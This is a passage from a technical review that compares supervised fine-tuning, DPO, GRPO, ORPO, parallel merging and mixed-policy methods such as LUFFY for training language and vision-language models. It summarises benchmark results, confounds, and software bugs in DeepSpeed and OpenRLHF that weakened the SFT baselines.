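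The starting model and the GRPO model gave short answers, but the SFT model's answers were more than ten times as long. On MathVision, it wrote the word "wait" about 249,000 times, while the other two never used it. The team first tried running GRPO on the SFT model with the 4,000-token limit they had set for GRPO alone. Early in training, the limit cut off a fifth of the answers, and the run collapsed. They raised the limit to 16,000 for the two-stage run, so the two GRPO runs differ in token limit as well as starting model.

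SFT and GRPO also had different effects on easy and hard questions, which the average doesn't show. The team sorted the test questions by how often the starting model got them right in 16 attempts. SFT lowered accuracy on the easiest questions and raised it on the hardest, where it did better than GRPO. GRPO raised accuracy at every level, though by less on the hardest. Many visual benchmarks consist largely of simple questions about what an image shows, and long reasoning can lower accuracy on these. On MathVision, one of the harder tests, the three trained models scored within a point of one another, so the case for skipping SFT depends partly on what the developer wants the model to do.

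*VideoAuto-R1* (2026), a paper on a model that answers questions about videos, reports the same pattern. Qwen2.5-VL averaged 62.6 across three benchmarks before further training, 59.3 after SFT on a public set of reasoning examples, 64.6 after reinforcement learning alone, and 59.8 after both. The paper attributes the drop to the quality of the reasoning examples. It adds that a modern starting model has already learned much of what SFT used to teach, including how to lay out its reasoning, so poor examples are more likely to harm the model than improve it.

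### When the model has a new procedure to learn

SFT helped a vision-language model when the task required a procedure that the model didn't already follow. *Think, Look, and Revise* (2026) introduces ReVISE-3B, which answers visual questions over several turns. The model has to write a valid request to a tool, use the result, and correct its answer if the result conflicts with it. On CVBench, a test of visual perception, it scored 75.3 with GRPO alone, 77.9 with SFT alone and 83.8 with both. On CountBench, a test of counting, it scored 72.0, 72.4 and 74.9, in the same order.

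SFT probably helped by solving the cold-start problem, since GRPO alone would rarely have sampled the whole procedure. The two-stage model was also trained on data that the GRPO-only model wasn't, so part of its lead may come from the extra training.

*Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares ways to train a model that turns images and instructions into a robot's movements. After a million steps, PPO was ahead when it started from an SFT model. That model coped fairly well with unfamiliar images and instructions but less well with situations that called for unfamiliar actions, probably because it had fitted the demonstrated movements closely, which made them harder for PPO to change.

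DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1 are the best-known example of the same choice in language models. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, using automatic checks as the reward. It learned to reason without worked solutions to imitate, which showed that SFT wasn't essential for that ability. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), DeepSeek found that training was slow and that the answers were poorly structured and switched between languages. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with an SFT stage.

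The reward helps explain these faults. A program that checks the final answer gives full marks to a correct solution that switches between English and Chinese halfway through. Reinforcement learning with this reward doesn't discourage the switch unless the developer adds a separate reward for keeping to one language, whereas SFT examples in one language discourage it from the start. However, the two finished models also differ because of R1's later rounds of training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the first SFT stage.

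### Thomson's training without another SFT stage

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe a case in which a developer deliberately left SFT out. Thomson Reuters built the model for legal, tax and news work, starting from Qwen3.5-397B, an open model that already follows instructions. The training had three parts:

1. The developers changed the model's expressed values by editing its parameters directly and then running DPO.
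2. They continued pre-training on 200 billion tokens of selected text, and merged the result with other parameters to protect general abilities.
3. They ran two rounds of DPO and two of reinforcement learning, ending with long research tasks.

Thomson's developers decided against a separate SFT stage because they think SFT changes a model's behaviour too aggressively and makes it forget quickly, even when the data are broad. They found DPO and reinforcement learning the least damaging of their methods, provided that the preference data and training tasks were good. The average on their own set of benchmarks rose from 73.0 for the Qwen model to 78.5 for Thomson. The score on a test of legal work by AI agents rose from 70.6 to 85.7, while the coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9.

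Thomson still learned by imitation, though. Qwen's developers had already trained the starting model to be an assistant. For continued pre-training, Thomson's developers rewrote some of the text to look more like the data of later stages, which they call a "soft warm start". In the first part, they also added an SFT term to the DPO loss, with a weight of 0.9 or 1.0. They therefore adapted a finished assistant without another round of SFT, which is much easier than turning a base model into an assistant without any SFT.

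This also limits what we can infer about SFT from the overall gain. Continued pre-training, merging, DPO and reinforcement learning all contributed to the rise from 73.0 to 78.5, and the score doesn't show how much each one added.

### Small language models

Two studies of small language models compared SFT, DPO and the combination directly. In both, the combination came first, but by very little.

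*Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (Pant, 2025) describes training OPT-350M, a 350-million-parameter base model from Meta, on Anthropic's human comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. SFT used only the preferred answers. Pant then tested each model on 50 ordinary requests and 50 that contained the words "kill", "murder" or "rape". A public reward model scored the answers, and Pant set the minimum scores for an answer to count as helpful or harmless.

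| | Harmless | Helpful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42% | 22% | 32% |
| SFT | 48% | 56% | 52% |
| DPO | 36% | 46% | 41% |
| SFT, then DPO | 44% | 66% | 55% |

Pant concludes that the combination beats the other models on every measure, but SFT alone scores higher on harmlessness. The 3-point lead in the average amounts to three answers out of 100, which could easily be chance.

The training was also unequal. SFT updated the whole model for two epochs, while DPO used LoRA for one epoch because the available hardware couldn't handle more. The DPO model's low score may therefore reflect lighter training more than any weakness of DPO without SFT. The combined model trained for three epochs in all, so its small lead over SFT might have come from the extra training.

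In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, using about 283,000 labelled examples. For DPO, the correct label was the preferred answer and the wrong label was the rejected one. Accuracy was 89.87% with SFT alone, 89.46% with DPO alone, and 90.05% with nine epochs of SFT followed by DPO. Starting DPO after only three epochs of SFT gave 89.77%, slightly below SFT alone.

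DPO did well without SFT here because the two losses are almost the same on this task. The DPO loss that Feng and Yang give has no reference model:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log P(y_w\mid x)-\log P(y_l\mid x)]\big)$$

With only two possible labels, $P(y_l\mid x) = 1 - P(y_w\mid x)$, so the difference in brackets is the log-odds of the correct label. $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability, so at β = 1 the loss is exactly $-\log P(y_w\mid x)$, the SFT loss. The experiment's β of 0.2 changes how strongly each example counts but not which label the model should choose. The experiment is weak evidence about open-ended answers, where the rejected answer carries information that the chosen one doesn't.

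The comparison wasn't quite equal either. Feng and Yang tuned the learning rate and β for DPO on a model that had finished SFT, then used the same settings for DPO alone. They ran each version once and regard the differences as descriptive.

They also trained GPT-2 to continue Shakespeare's sonnets, with Shakespeare's own lines as the preferred answers and the model's attempts as the rejected ones. The best versions of DPO scored 0.19 and 0.28 higher than SFT on a measure of overlap with the original text, but changing the random seed alone typically moves that measure by about 0.28. The gain disappeared when they increased the number of pairs from 65 to 325 by reusing the same prompts.

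### The comparisons side by side

The table lists the comparisons that have scores for at least two of the options. Scores are comparable only within a row, because different rows use different tests.

| Study and model | Training data | Second stage and reward | Start | SFT only | Second stage only | Both | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ettinger and colleagues, Olmo 3 7B Think | Reasoning and chat | DPO, larger model's answer preferred | – | 70.1 | – | 72.7 | No run without SFT |
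| Chen, Tu and colleagues, Qwen2-VL-7B, instruction-tuned | Visual questions | GRPO, mostly automatic checks | 28.8 | – | 32.5 | 19.8 | SFT answers based on captions |
| Chen, Tu and colleagues, Qwen2-VL-7B, base | Visual questions | GRPO, mostly automatic checks | – | – | 30.7 | 25.7 | SFT answers based on captions |
| Chen, Yu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | The same visual questions for both stages | GRPO, automatic checks | 50.3 | 51.4 | 55.1 | 51.4 | Different limits on answer length |
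| *VideoAuto-R1*, Qwen2.5-VL | Questions about videos | GRPO, automatic checks | 62.6 | 59.3 | 64.6 | 59.8 | Poor reasoning examples |
| *Think, Look, and Revise*, ReVISE-3B | Visual questions with tools | GRPO | – | 75.2 | 73.7 | 79.4 | Extra data for the two-stage model |
| Pant, OPT-350M | Helpful and harmless answers | DPO, human comparisons | 32 | 52 | 41 | 55 | Unequal training, 100 test prompts |
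| Feng and Yang, GPT-2 | Pairs of questions | DPO, correct label preferred | – | 89.87 | 89.46 | 90.05 | Nearly identical losses, single runs |

### Conditions that favour keeping or dropping SFT

The best-supported condition is the strength of the starting model. In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen model to solve problems by writing logical formulas for a program called Z3 to check. They ran SFT on successful solutions, then DPO on pairs contrasting those solutions with failed or poorly supported ones. The table shows how often each model solved a problem on all four attempts.

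| Model size | Start | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 64.1% | 89.2% | 91.7% |
| 9 billion | 85.8% | 92.3% | 93.4% |
| 27 billion | 97.7% | 97.1% | 98.6% |

As model size increased, the gain from SFT shrank from 25 points to 6.5 and then became a small loss, while DPO still helped at every size. The largest model had little room to improve, which accounts for part of the trend. But as with Olmo 3, training on comparisons between good and bad solutions still improved the model after imitation had stopped helping.

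The survey by Yu and colleagues cites a vision-language study with a similar result, in which SFT mainly helped reinforcement learning when the starting model was weak and could do harm when it was strong. In the experiment with R1's captions, SFT lowered the score of the instruction-tuned model, which already answered well, by 12.7 points and that of the base model by 5.0. The 2026 review *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* calls SFT essential when a model doesn't know the task or rarely produces a successful answer.

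The source of the SFT answers matters too. Chen, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on two sets of solutions to the same 1,000 text-only questions. With R1's solutions, the average on the five visual benchmarks rose from 50.3 to 52.5. With solutions from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, it fell to 48.7, although the model's answers became 8 to 15 times longer. Training on the 34,000 visual solutions gave 51.4, which is lower than the score from R1's 1,000. The two-stage run started from the model trained on those 34,000, so it didn't test the team's best SFT data.

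Imitating a stronger model can make a model worse, as it did when Olmo 3 imitated Qwen3-32B. A developer can test a sample of SFT data by training on it briefly and checking whether scores fall. This test detects the worst cases, such as R1's captioned solutions, but not data that raise the SFT score and still hold back later training.

There is less evidence about the effect of the distance between the two stages' data. Chen, Yu and colleagues used the same questions for both stages and gained nothing from combining the stages, so sharing questions wasn't enough. The form of the answers may matter more. ReVISE-3B's SFT examples taught the procedure that GRPO then improved. In the synergy experiment, SFT taught long answers, while GRPO alone did better with short ones. None of these teams varied the distance while keeping the quality and amount of data fixed, so this explanation is no more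 than plausible.

The successes and failures also differed in the type of reward. Reinforcement learning alone did better where programs could check most of the answers and the starting model already got some of them right, so there was no cold-start problem for SFT to solve. Benchmarks of correct answers also don't measure readability, so they can understate what a chat assistant would lose by skipping SFT.

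When the reward comes from preferences, the evidence leans towards keeping some SFT. SFT followed by preference optimisation narrowly did best in Pant's test with human comparisons, and it also did best in much of the larger budget study. Meta kept a light SFT stage in Llama 4, even after finding that too much SFT restricted later training. But the controlled comparisons used models of at most 8 billion parameters, and none had people judge the finished models' answers.

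## Whether training both objectives together works better

A developer can also train on both objectives at the same time, in the hope that the model won't forget its example answers while it learns preferences. One study using preference data found a large advantage for joint training, although its test probably favoured models that kept the style of the SFT data. Several papers reported that joint methods beat SFT followed by reinforcement learning in mathematics with automatically checked answers. However, software bugs had weakened the SFT models in some of those comparisons. After other researchers fixed the bugs, the two-stage pipeline scored higher on mathematics than any of the joint methods they compared it with.

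### A proof that separate stages can miss the best compromise

Niu and colleagues concluded from their theorems that developers should treat the two stages as one problem. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, make a more specific case for this. They combine the two losses with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

$$f_\lambda(\theta) = \lambda f_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + (1-\lambda) f_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)$$

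They prove that on some datasets, if DPO and then SFT run for the same number of steps, the final model's combined loss stays at least a fixed amount above the minimum, however long the stages last.

The proof uses a model with a single parameter θ, one preference pair and one SFT example. The two losses simplify to

$$f_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = \log\big(1+e^{5+\theta/2}\big), \qquad f_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \log\big(1+e^{-\theta/2}\big)$$

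DPO pushes θ down and SFT pushes it up.

| θ | DPO loss | SFT loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.69 | 5.01 | 2.85 |
| −5 | 2.58 | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| 0 | 5.01 | 0.69 | 2.85 |
| 5 | 7.50 | 0.08 | 3.79 |

With equal weights, the average loss is lowest at θ = −5. A long DPO stage moves θ below −10, where the DPO loss is nearly flat and each step changes θ very little. SFT then starts where its loss is steep, so the same number of steps moves θ past 0. The average loss ends at least 0.27 above its minimum.

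However, θ passes through −5 on its way up. A developer who stopped SFT at that moment would have the best compromise without any joint training. The theorem shows that two long stages of equal length can fail, but it doesn't rule out success with a well-timed second stage. The proof also works through only λ = 0.5, although the theorem covers every λ between 0 and 1.

Fine-tuning a finished assistant on new examples puts SFT after DPO, but most developers run SFT first. The SFT model then becomes DPO's reference model, which changes the DPO loss, so the proof doesn't apply directly to this order.

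### Alternating between DPO and SFT

The obvious alternative is to minimise the combined loss directly, but the trainer then has to hold the calculations for both losses in memory. On the small model Pythia-1B, this raised the running time by more than 50%. Fernando and colleagues propose two cheaper methods that update the model on one loss at a time. ALRIGHT chooses the loss at random:

1. The developer sets λ, the share of updates that should go to DPO.
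2. At each step, the program picks DPO with probability λ and SFT otherwise.
3. It draws examples from the matching dataset and updates the model on that loss.

With λ = 0.75, about three updates in four use preference pairs. Each update follows the gradient of the combined loss when averaged over the random choices. The team proved that, for a simplified model with one adjustable layer, the distance from the best compromise shrinks at least as fast as $\log T/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. Increasing $T$ from 1,000 to 100,000 makes this bound about six times smaller.

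MAXRIGHT chooses the loss that has more room to improve:

1. Two separate training runs estimate the lowest loss that the model can reach on each objective.
2. The program measures how far each current loss is above that minimum. It multiplies the DPO gap by λ and the SFT gap by 1 − λ.
3. It updates the model on the objective with the larger result.
4. To save time, it measures both gaps only every ten steps or so. In between, it refreshes only the gap for the objective it is training.

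MAXRIGHT chooses the objective with the larger weighted gap for each update, multiplying the DPO gap by λ and the SFT gap by 1 − λ. Suppose the DPO gap is 0.2 and the SFT gap is 0.3. With λ = 0.5, the weighted gaps are 0.10 and 0.15, so the next update uses SFT. With λ = 0.75, they are 0.15 and 0.075, so it uses DPO. On Pythia-1B, MAXRIGHT came closest to the lowest loss on both objectives at once. When both gaps were measured only every 1,000 steps, the model swung back and forth between the objectives.

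### The results on Llama 3

The team then trained Llama-3-8B with LoRA. The SFT data were instructions with answers written by GPT-4, and the preference data were Anthropic's human comparisons. GPT-4-Turbo compared each model's answers with the answers people had preferred in Anthropic's test set. The table gives the share of comparisons the model won and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The three columns under each heading show results with a quarter, half and three quarters of the weight on DPO. For sequential training, the team set this weight by dividing four epochs between the two stages.

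| | Win rate, ¼ DPO | ½ | ¾ | MMLU, ¼ DPO | ½ | ¾ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 57.2% | 65.6% | 59.4% | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 |
| Combined loss | 81.9% | 84.2% | 88.4% | 73.5 | 73.4 | 72.3 |
| ALRIGHT | 88.3% | 85.8% | 87.3% | 74.7 | 72.7 | 75.5 |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.6% | 86.1% | 83.8% | 72.4 | 73.4 | 74.2 |

The differences on MMLU are small and don't all favour the same method, but joint training won far more comparisons than sequential training. The paper's appendix indicates that the sequential runs did SFT first, so the table covers the usual pipeline rather than the reverse order analysed in the theorem.

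The win rate may measure how well a model keeps GPT-4's style more than how well it learns human preferences. When asked what goes in a tackle box, a sequentially trained model began "Lures for fish. And stuff. Hooks. And maybe a worm." This sounds like the casual dialogue in much of Anthropic's dataset. The ALRIGHT model listed the usual equipment in full sentences, much as GPT-4 would, and a version of GPT-4 was the judge. On Pythia-1B, sequential training in the same order reached a lower DPO loss than ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT did, so it had fitted the preference data more closely. But it forgot more of what SFT had taught, which is a real drawback for a developer who wants both.

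The joint runs could stop early once they reached a target, while the sequential runs had no stopping rule. This could also have widened the gap, because an overlong second stage is what causes the trouble in the one-parameter example. GPT-4-Turbo may also rate longer answers higher, and the team doesn't report a length-controlled win rate.

Joint training still involved a separate SFT run here. DPO needs a reference model, and the team produced one with four epochs of SFT on the GPT-4 answers.

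### One loss for both objectives

ORPO removes the reference model as well. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on only the preferred answers in Anthropic's comparisons, and the rejected answers became more likely too. Both kinds of answer reply to the same question in similar language, so training on one also makes the other more likely. ORPO therefore adds a penalty on the rejected answers during SFT.

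Let $P(y)$ be the average probability the model gives to each token of an answer (strictly, the geometric mean). The odds of the answer are $P/(1-P)$, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log P(y_w) - \lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{P(y_w)/(1-P(y_w))}{P(y_l)/(1-P(y_l))}\right)$$

The first term is the usual SFT loss on the preferred answer, averaged over tokens. The other term is a contrast loss, which falls as the preferred answer's odds rise relative to those of the rejected one. An invented example with λ = 0.1 shows how they work together:

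| | $P(y_w)$ | $P(y_l)$ | Ratio of odds | SFT loss | Contrast loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Both answers become likelier | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.3 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Only the preferred one does | 0.80 | 0.40 | 6.0 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

Ordinary SFT gives the last two rows the same loss, while ORPO gives the last row a lower loss. Because λ is small, most of ORPO's training signal still comes from imitation. ORPO keeps only one model in memory and needs half as many forward passes per batch as DPO.

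Hong and colleagues compared ORPO with one epoch of SFT followed by DPO. On Anthropic's data, a reward model scored ORPO's answers higher 41.7% of the time at 125 million parameters, 49.4% at 350 million and 70.9% at 1.3 billion. On UltraFeedback, the figures were 48.8%, 50.5% and 57.8%. ORPO therefore lost or roughly tied at the two smaller sizes and won at the largest. They also trained the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 both ways and used GPT-4 to compare its answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Phi-2 won 71.8% of comparisons when trained with ORPO and 50.6% when trained with SFT followed by DPO.

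The Phi-2 baseline may have been poor. DPO had improved on SFT by only about two points, and when the team ran the same two-stage recipe on Llama 2 7B, they couldn't evaluate the resulting model's answers. Other developers had trained good assistants with SFT and DPO by then, so the team's settings were probably unsuitable. Models trained with ORPO also gave more similar answers when asked the same question repeatedly, which could matter to a developer planning further reinforcement learning.

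Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, gave the two-stage option a fairer test. Using Llama 3.1 8B and the UltraFeedback dataset, they compared ORPO in its original form, trained directly from the base model, with an SFT stage followed by ORPO. They tuned the settings of each and gave both a similar amount of training. The separate SFT stage improved both ORPO and ASFT, another method designed to work in a single stage.

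Their explanation begins with the algebra of the contrast loss, which expands to

$$-\log P(y_w) - \log\big(1-P(y_l)\big) + \log\big(P(y_w)(1-P(y_l)) + P(y_l)(1-P(y_w))\big)$$

The first term here is the SFT loss, so ORPO's explicit SFT term duplicates a term already in the contrast loss. The team therefore suspected that a separate SFT stage would make better use of the data. ORPO also has no β in its odds, and the team found that adding one helped further. After tuning, none of the methods they tested beat DPO. Most methods reached at least 95% of their full score with 5 to 10% of the SFT data, so the SFT stage could be small.

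For preferences, this is better evidence about one-stage training than the original ORPO comparisons, because the team tuned both options and trained them for a similar time. It also fits the security study in which ORPO improved after longer SFT. But the ratings in UltraFeedback came from a language model, and language models also judged the answers.

### Training in parallel and merging the results

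A different way to avoid forgetting is to train two copies of the base model separately and combine them at the end. Pentyala, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAFT*, do this with LoRA adapters:

1. They train one adapter on the base model with SFT and another on the same base model with DPO.
2. During SFT, they add a penalty on the total size of the parameter changes. This leaves more than 90% of the changes close to zero. DPO produced mostly tiny changes without any penalty.
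3. They add the two sets of changes to the base model with a merging rule.

The penalty is meant to stop the two adapters from overwriting each other. TIES, a merging rule, also handles changes in opposite directions. It keeps the largest changes in each adapter, finds the dominant direction for each parameter, and averages only the changes in that direction. If SFT raised a parameter by 0.03 and DPO lowered it by 0.01, a plain average would raise it by 0.01, while TIES would raise it by 0.03.

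The table gives average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, including MMLU and GSM8K. PAFT's row gives the score from the best merging rule for each model.

| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 60.7 | 62.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 63.5 | 58.8 |
| SFT with the size penalty, then DPO | 63.9 | 58.9 |
| Parallel training merged by TIES, without the size penalty | 58.9 | 61.1 |
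| PAFT | 65.2 | 66.3 |

PAFT beat the better sequential run by 1.4 points on Mistral-7B and by 7.4 points on Llama-3-8B. On Llama, however, DPO had lowered the SFT model's score by almost 4 points. Such a drop is unusual enough to suggest that the settings, which came from a recipe for a Mistral model, didn't suit Llama. The merging rule also matters a great deal. Without the size penalty, merging by TIES left Mistral-7B below SFT alone, while a simpler rule that adds the changes together gave a score of 64.7.

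These benchmarks have fixed correct answers, so they measure how much ability a model kept and are weak evidence of whether people would prefer its answers. Pentyala and colleagues also tested two merged models on open-ended instructions, but they built these from other base models and didn't train sequential versions for comparison. This scheme also applies DPO to the base model without any SFT first, which worked badly for mathematics in the budget study by Raghavendra and colleagues.

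### Adding expert answers to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning samples new answers throughout training, so combining it with SFT takes a different form. Mixed-policy training uses the model's own answers and an expert's in the same run. The two kinds of update are closer than they look. As *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* explains, SFT has the same gradient as reinforcement learning with an unusual reward. The reward is zero for every answer except the exact example, and for that one it is

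$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

If the model would write the example once in 100 attempts, the reward is 100, which makes up for how rarely the model would sample it. Anyone designing a mixed method has to choose how much of this extra weight to keep.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, introduced one of the best-known methods, LUFFY. It changes GRPO as follows:

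1. For each mathematics problem, the model writes seven answers. LUFFY adds a correct solution by DeepSeek R1 as the eighth.
2. A program scores all eight, with 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.
3. GRPO then continues as usual, with each answer's advantage measured against the average of all eight.

If all seven of the model's answers are wrong, the average reward is 0.125. R1's solution gets an advantage of 0.875 and each wrong answer gets −0.125, so the model mainly imitates R1. Under ordinary GRPO, the model would learn nothing from that problem. If six of the seven are right, the average is 0.875 and every correct answer, including R1's, gets an advantage of only 0.125. The model therefore imitates R1 less on each problem as it learns to solve it.

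R1's tokens need an adjustment because the model didn't sample them. LUFFY uses an importance weight, the same kind of ratio that PEAR applies to later tokens. In practice, Yan and colleagues treat R1's own probabilities as 1, so each token's weight is simply the probability $p$ that the model gives it. This nearly removes the unfamiliar tokens from training, though they are the ones with most to teach, and the model's answers soon became too uniform. A step called policy shaping replaces $p$ with $p/(p+0.1)$, which changes the weights on the log-probability gradient:

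| Token's probability | SFT | LUFFY without shaping | LUFFY with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

Shaping makes a token with a probability of 0.9 count about the same as one with 0.01, rather than 90 times as much.

HPT has the model attempt a problem several times, then uses reinforcement learning if the success rate is above a threshold and SFT on an expert solution otherwise. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, describe the version they compare as using SFT only when every attempt fails. With eight attempts, a model would get SFT on nearly every visit to a problem it almost never solves, but on fewer than 1% of visits to a problem it solves half the time.

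SRFT applies both the SFT and reinforcement learning losses to every batch and sets their weights from the model's entropy. ReLIFT alternates between longer phases of reinforcement learning and SFT, using SFT on the problems that reinforcement learning left unsolved. Prefix-RFT gives the model the beginning of an expert solution and lets it write the rest.

Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 45,000 mathematics problems and reported these averages. The other subjects are science and general knowledge.

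| | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| Reinforcement learning with an added SFT loss | 40.1 | 46.0 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

Simply adding the SFT loss to reinforcement learning worked worse than either alone. LUFFY scored 1.9 points higher than the two-stage pipeline in mathematics and 13 points higher on other subjects, and it used 59% as much GPU time. On a set of hard problems, Llama 3.1 8B got no reward from ordinary reinforcement learning but improved steadily with LUFFY. Several later papers used the same training data and also reported gains over SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

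### The bugs in the SFT baselines

Limozin and colleagues found that the SFT models in some of these comparisons had not trained properly. The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used program for training large models. To save memory, trainers often split a batch into smaller parts, add up their gradients, and then update the model once. DeepSpeed can also run the update on the CPU, which frees more GPU memory. From September 2024, a bug in this option meant that only the first part's gradients reached the update, although training did not crash and the loss still fell. If a trainer split 64 examples into eight parts, the model learned from only eight examples.

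The other bug was in how OpenRLHF, a training framework, averaged the loss. Suppose one part of a batch has 100 answer tokens with an average loss of 2.0, and another has 900 with an average of 1.0. The correct average over all 1,000 tokens is 1.1. OpenRLHF averaged the two averages and got 1.5, which gave each token in the shorter part nine times as much influence as each token in the longer part.

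The mixed-policy methods ran in a different framework that doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the DeepSpeed bug weakened only the SFT models they were compared with. Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs one at a time and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B three times with each version. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks and one general-knowledge benchmark.

| SFT training | Average |
|---|---|
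| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
| Loss averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| DeepSpeed fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| Independent framework | 53.8 |

The agreement between the last two rows is strong evidence that the fixes are right. DeepSpeed's developers have since accepted the team's correction.

The bugs don't explain every weak baseline. Yan and colleagues' published SFT scores average 44.4 on the same six benchmarks, about 4 points below the new run with both bugs, so something else must also differ. SRFT's SFT baseline used larger batches than the other papers and a tenth of their learning rate. These settings lowered SFT's average from 53.8 to 48.3. HPT's developers don't give their SFT settings, and ReLIFT's haven't released their full configuration, so the team had to infer that the same problems affected those two baselines.

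### The corrected comparison

Limozin and colleagues then ran GRPO for 500 steps from the properly trained SFT models. They re-ran LUFFY and ReLIFT once each and took the other competing methods' scores from the published papers.

| | Source of scores | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, other subjects | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | New runs | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
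| SFT, then GRPO | New runs | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| LUFFY | Re-run | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT | Re-run | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |
| Prefix-RFT | Published | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| HPT | Published | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| SRFT | Published | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |

The two-stage pipeline leads in mathematics on both models. LUFFY scored lower in the re-run than in its own paper, but even its published 50.1 is well below the pipeline's 57.0, and below SFT alone. LUFFY's 13-point advantage over SFT and reinforcement learning on other subjects also disappeared. SRFT still leads on those subjects, with 62.5 against 59.9, so a developer who cares most about subjects outside the training data has some reason to consider SRFT.

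The difference is much larger on Llama because its pre-training contained less mathematics. After SFT, Llama began GRPO earning about 60% of the possible reward, whereas with LUFFY or ReLIFT it never got above 30% in 500 steps. This is the cold-start problem again. LUFFY's single expert solution lets the model learn something from a problem it can't solve, but the other seven answers in the group still fail and contribute little. A separate SFT stage trains on expert solutions alone until the model can produce correct solutions itself.

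Extra computing doesn't account for the lead over LUFFY and ReLIFT. Limozin and colleagues also tried a version with only 50 steps of GRPO and a higher learning rate. It scored 55.6 in mathematics with about 55% of LUFFY's computing and 41% of ReLIFT's. SFT needs little computing because the model doesn't have to generate any answers.

The comparison with the published scores is less secure, especially on Llama, where three of the mixed methods used a simpler prompt format because earlier researchers had found that the model couldn't follow the full one. Limozin and colleagues found that it could after proper SFT, but they didn't test the three methods with the full format. All the training used one set of mathematics problems with solutions by R1, and both models are small. The results overturn the published claims that these mixed methods beat the pipeline on mathematics, but they are much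 weaker evidence about code, other kinds of reasoning or larger models.

### Why preference training may be different

In the mathematics experiments, the two objectives mostly agree because R1's solutions are correct, so imitating them also raises the reward. But in preference training, the SFT examples and the comparisons often come from different sources and can favour different answers. Fernando and colleagues looked for such conflicts in their data by matching each preference prompt with the most similar SFT prompt. They found that for some similar prompts, the preferred answer and the SFT answer had almost nothing in common, which they regard as a possible sign of conflict. However, comparing tokens can't distinguish a disagreement from a difference in wording.

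The main advantage of a separate SFT stage in mathematics is also weaker with DPO. Limozin and colleagues attribute their result to the high reward at the start of GRPO, which matters less when the training pairs are fixed. SFT can still help DPO in other ways, as the tests of ORPO show. PPO relies on sampling, as GRPO does, but a reward model's graded scores may make it less dependent on a strong start. None of these studies compared joint training with SFT followed by PPO on human preferences.

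The software bugs don't invalidate the preference results either. Fernando and colleagues used OpenRLHF for both the sequential and the joint runs, so an error in its SFT loss could have changed all the scores without obviously favouring joint training. The doubts about their result come from the judge and the stopping rule. Settling them would require repeating the experiment with people comparing the answers and both kinds of training given the same chance to stop early.

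A developer can also run SFT first and then keep some imitation training in the second stage. InstructGPT did something similar by mixing pre-training text into its PPO stage, and many developers add an SFT term to the DPO loss. Limozin and colleagues think that mixed-policy training might still improve a model after proper SFT. None of the papers they examined had tried this, because each presented its method as a replacement for the two-stage pipeline.
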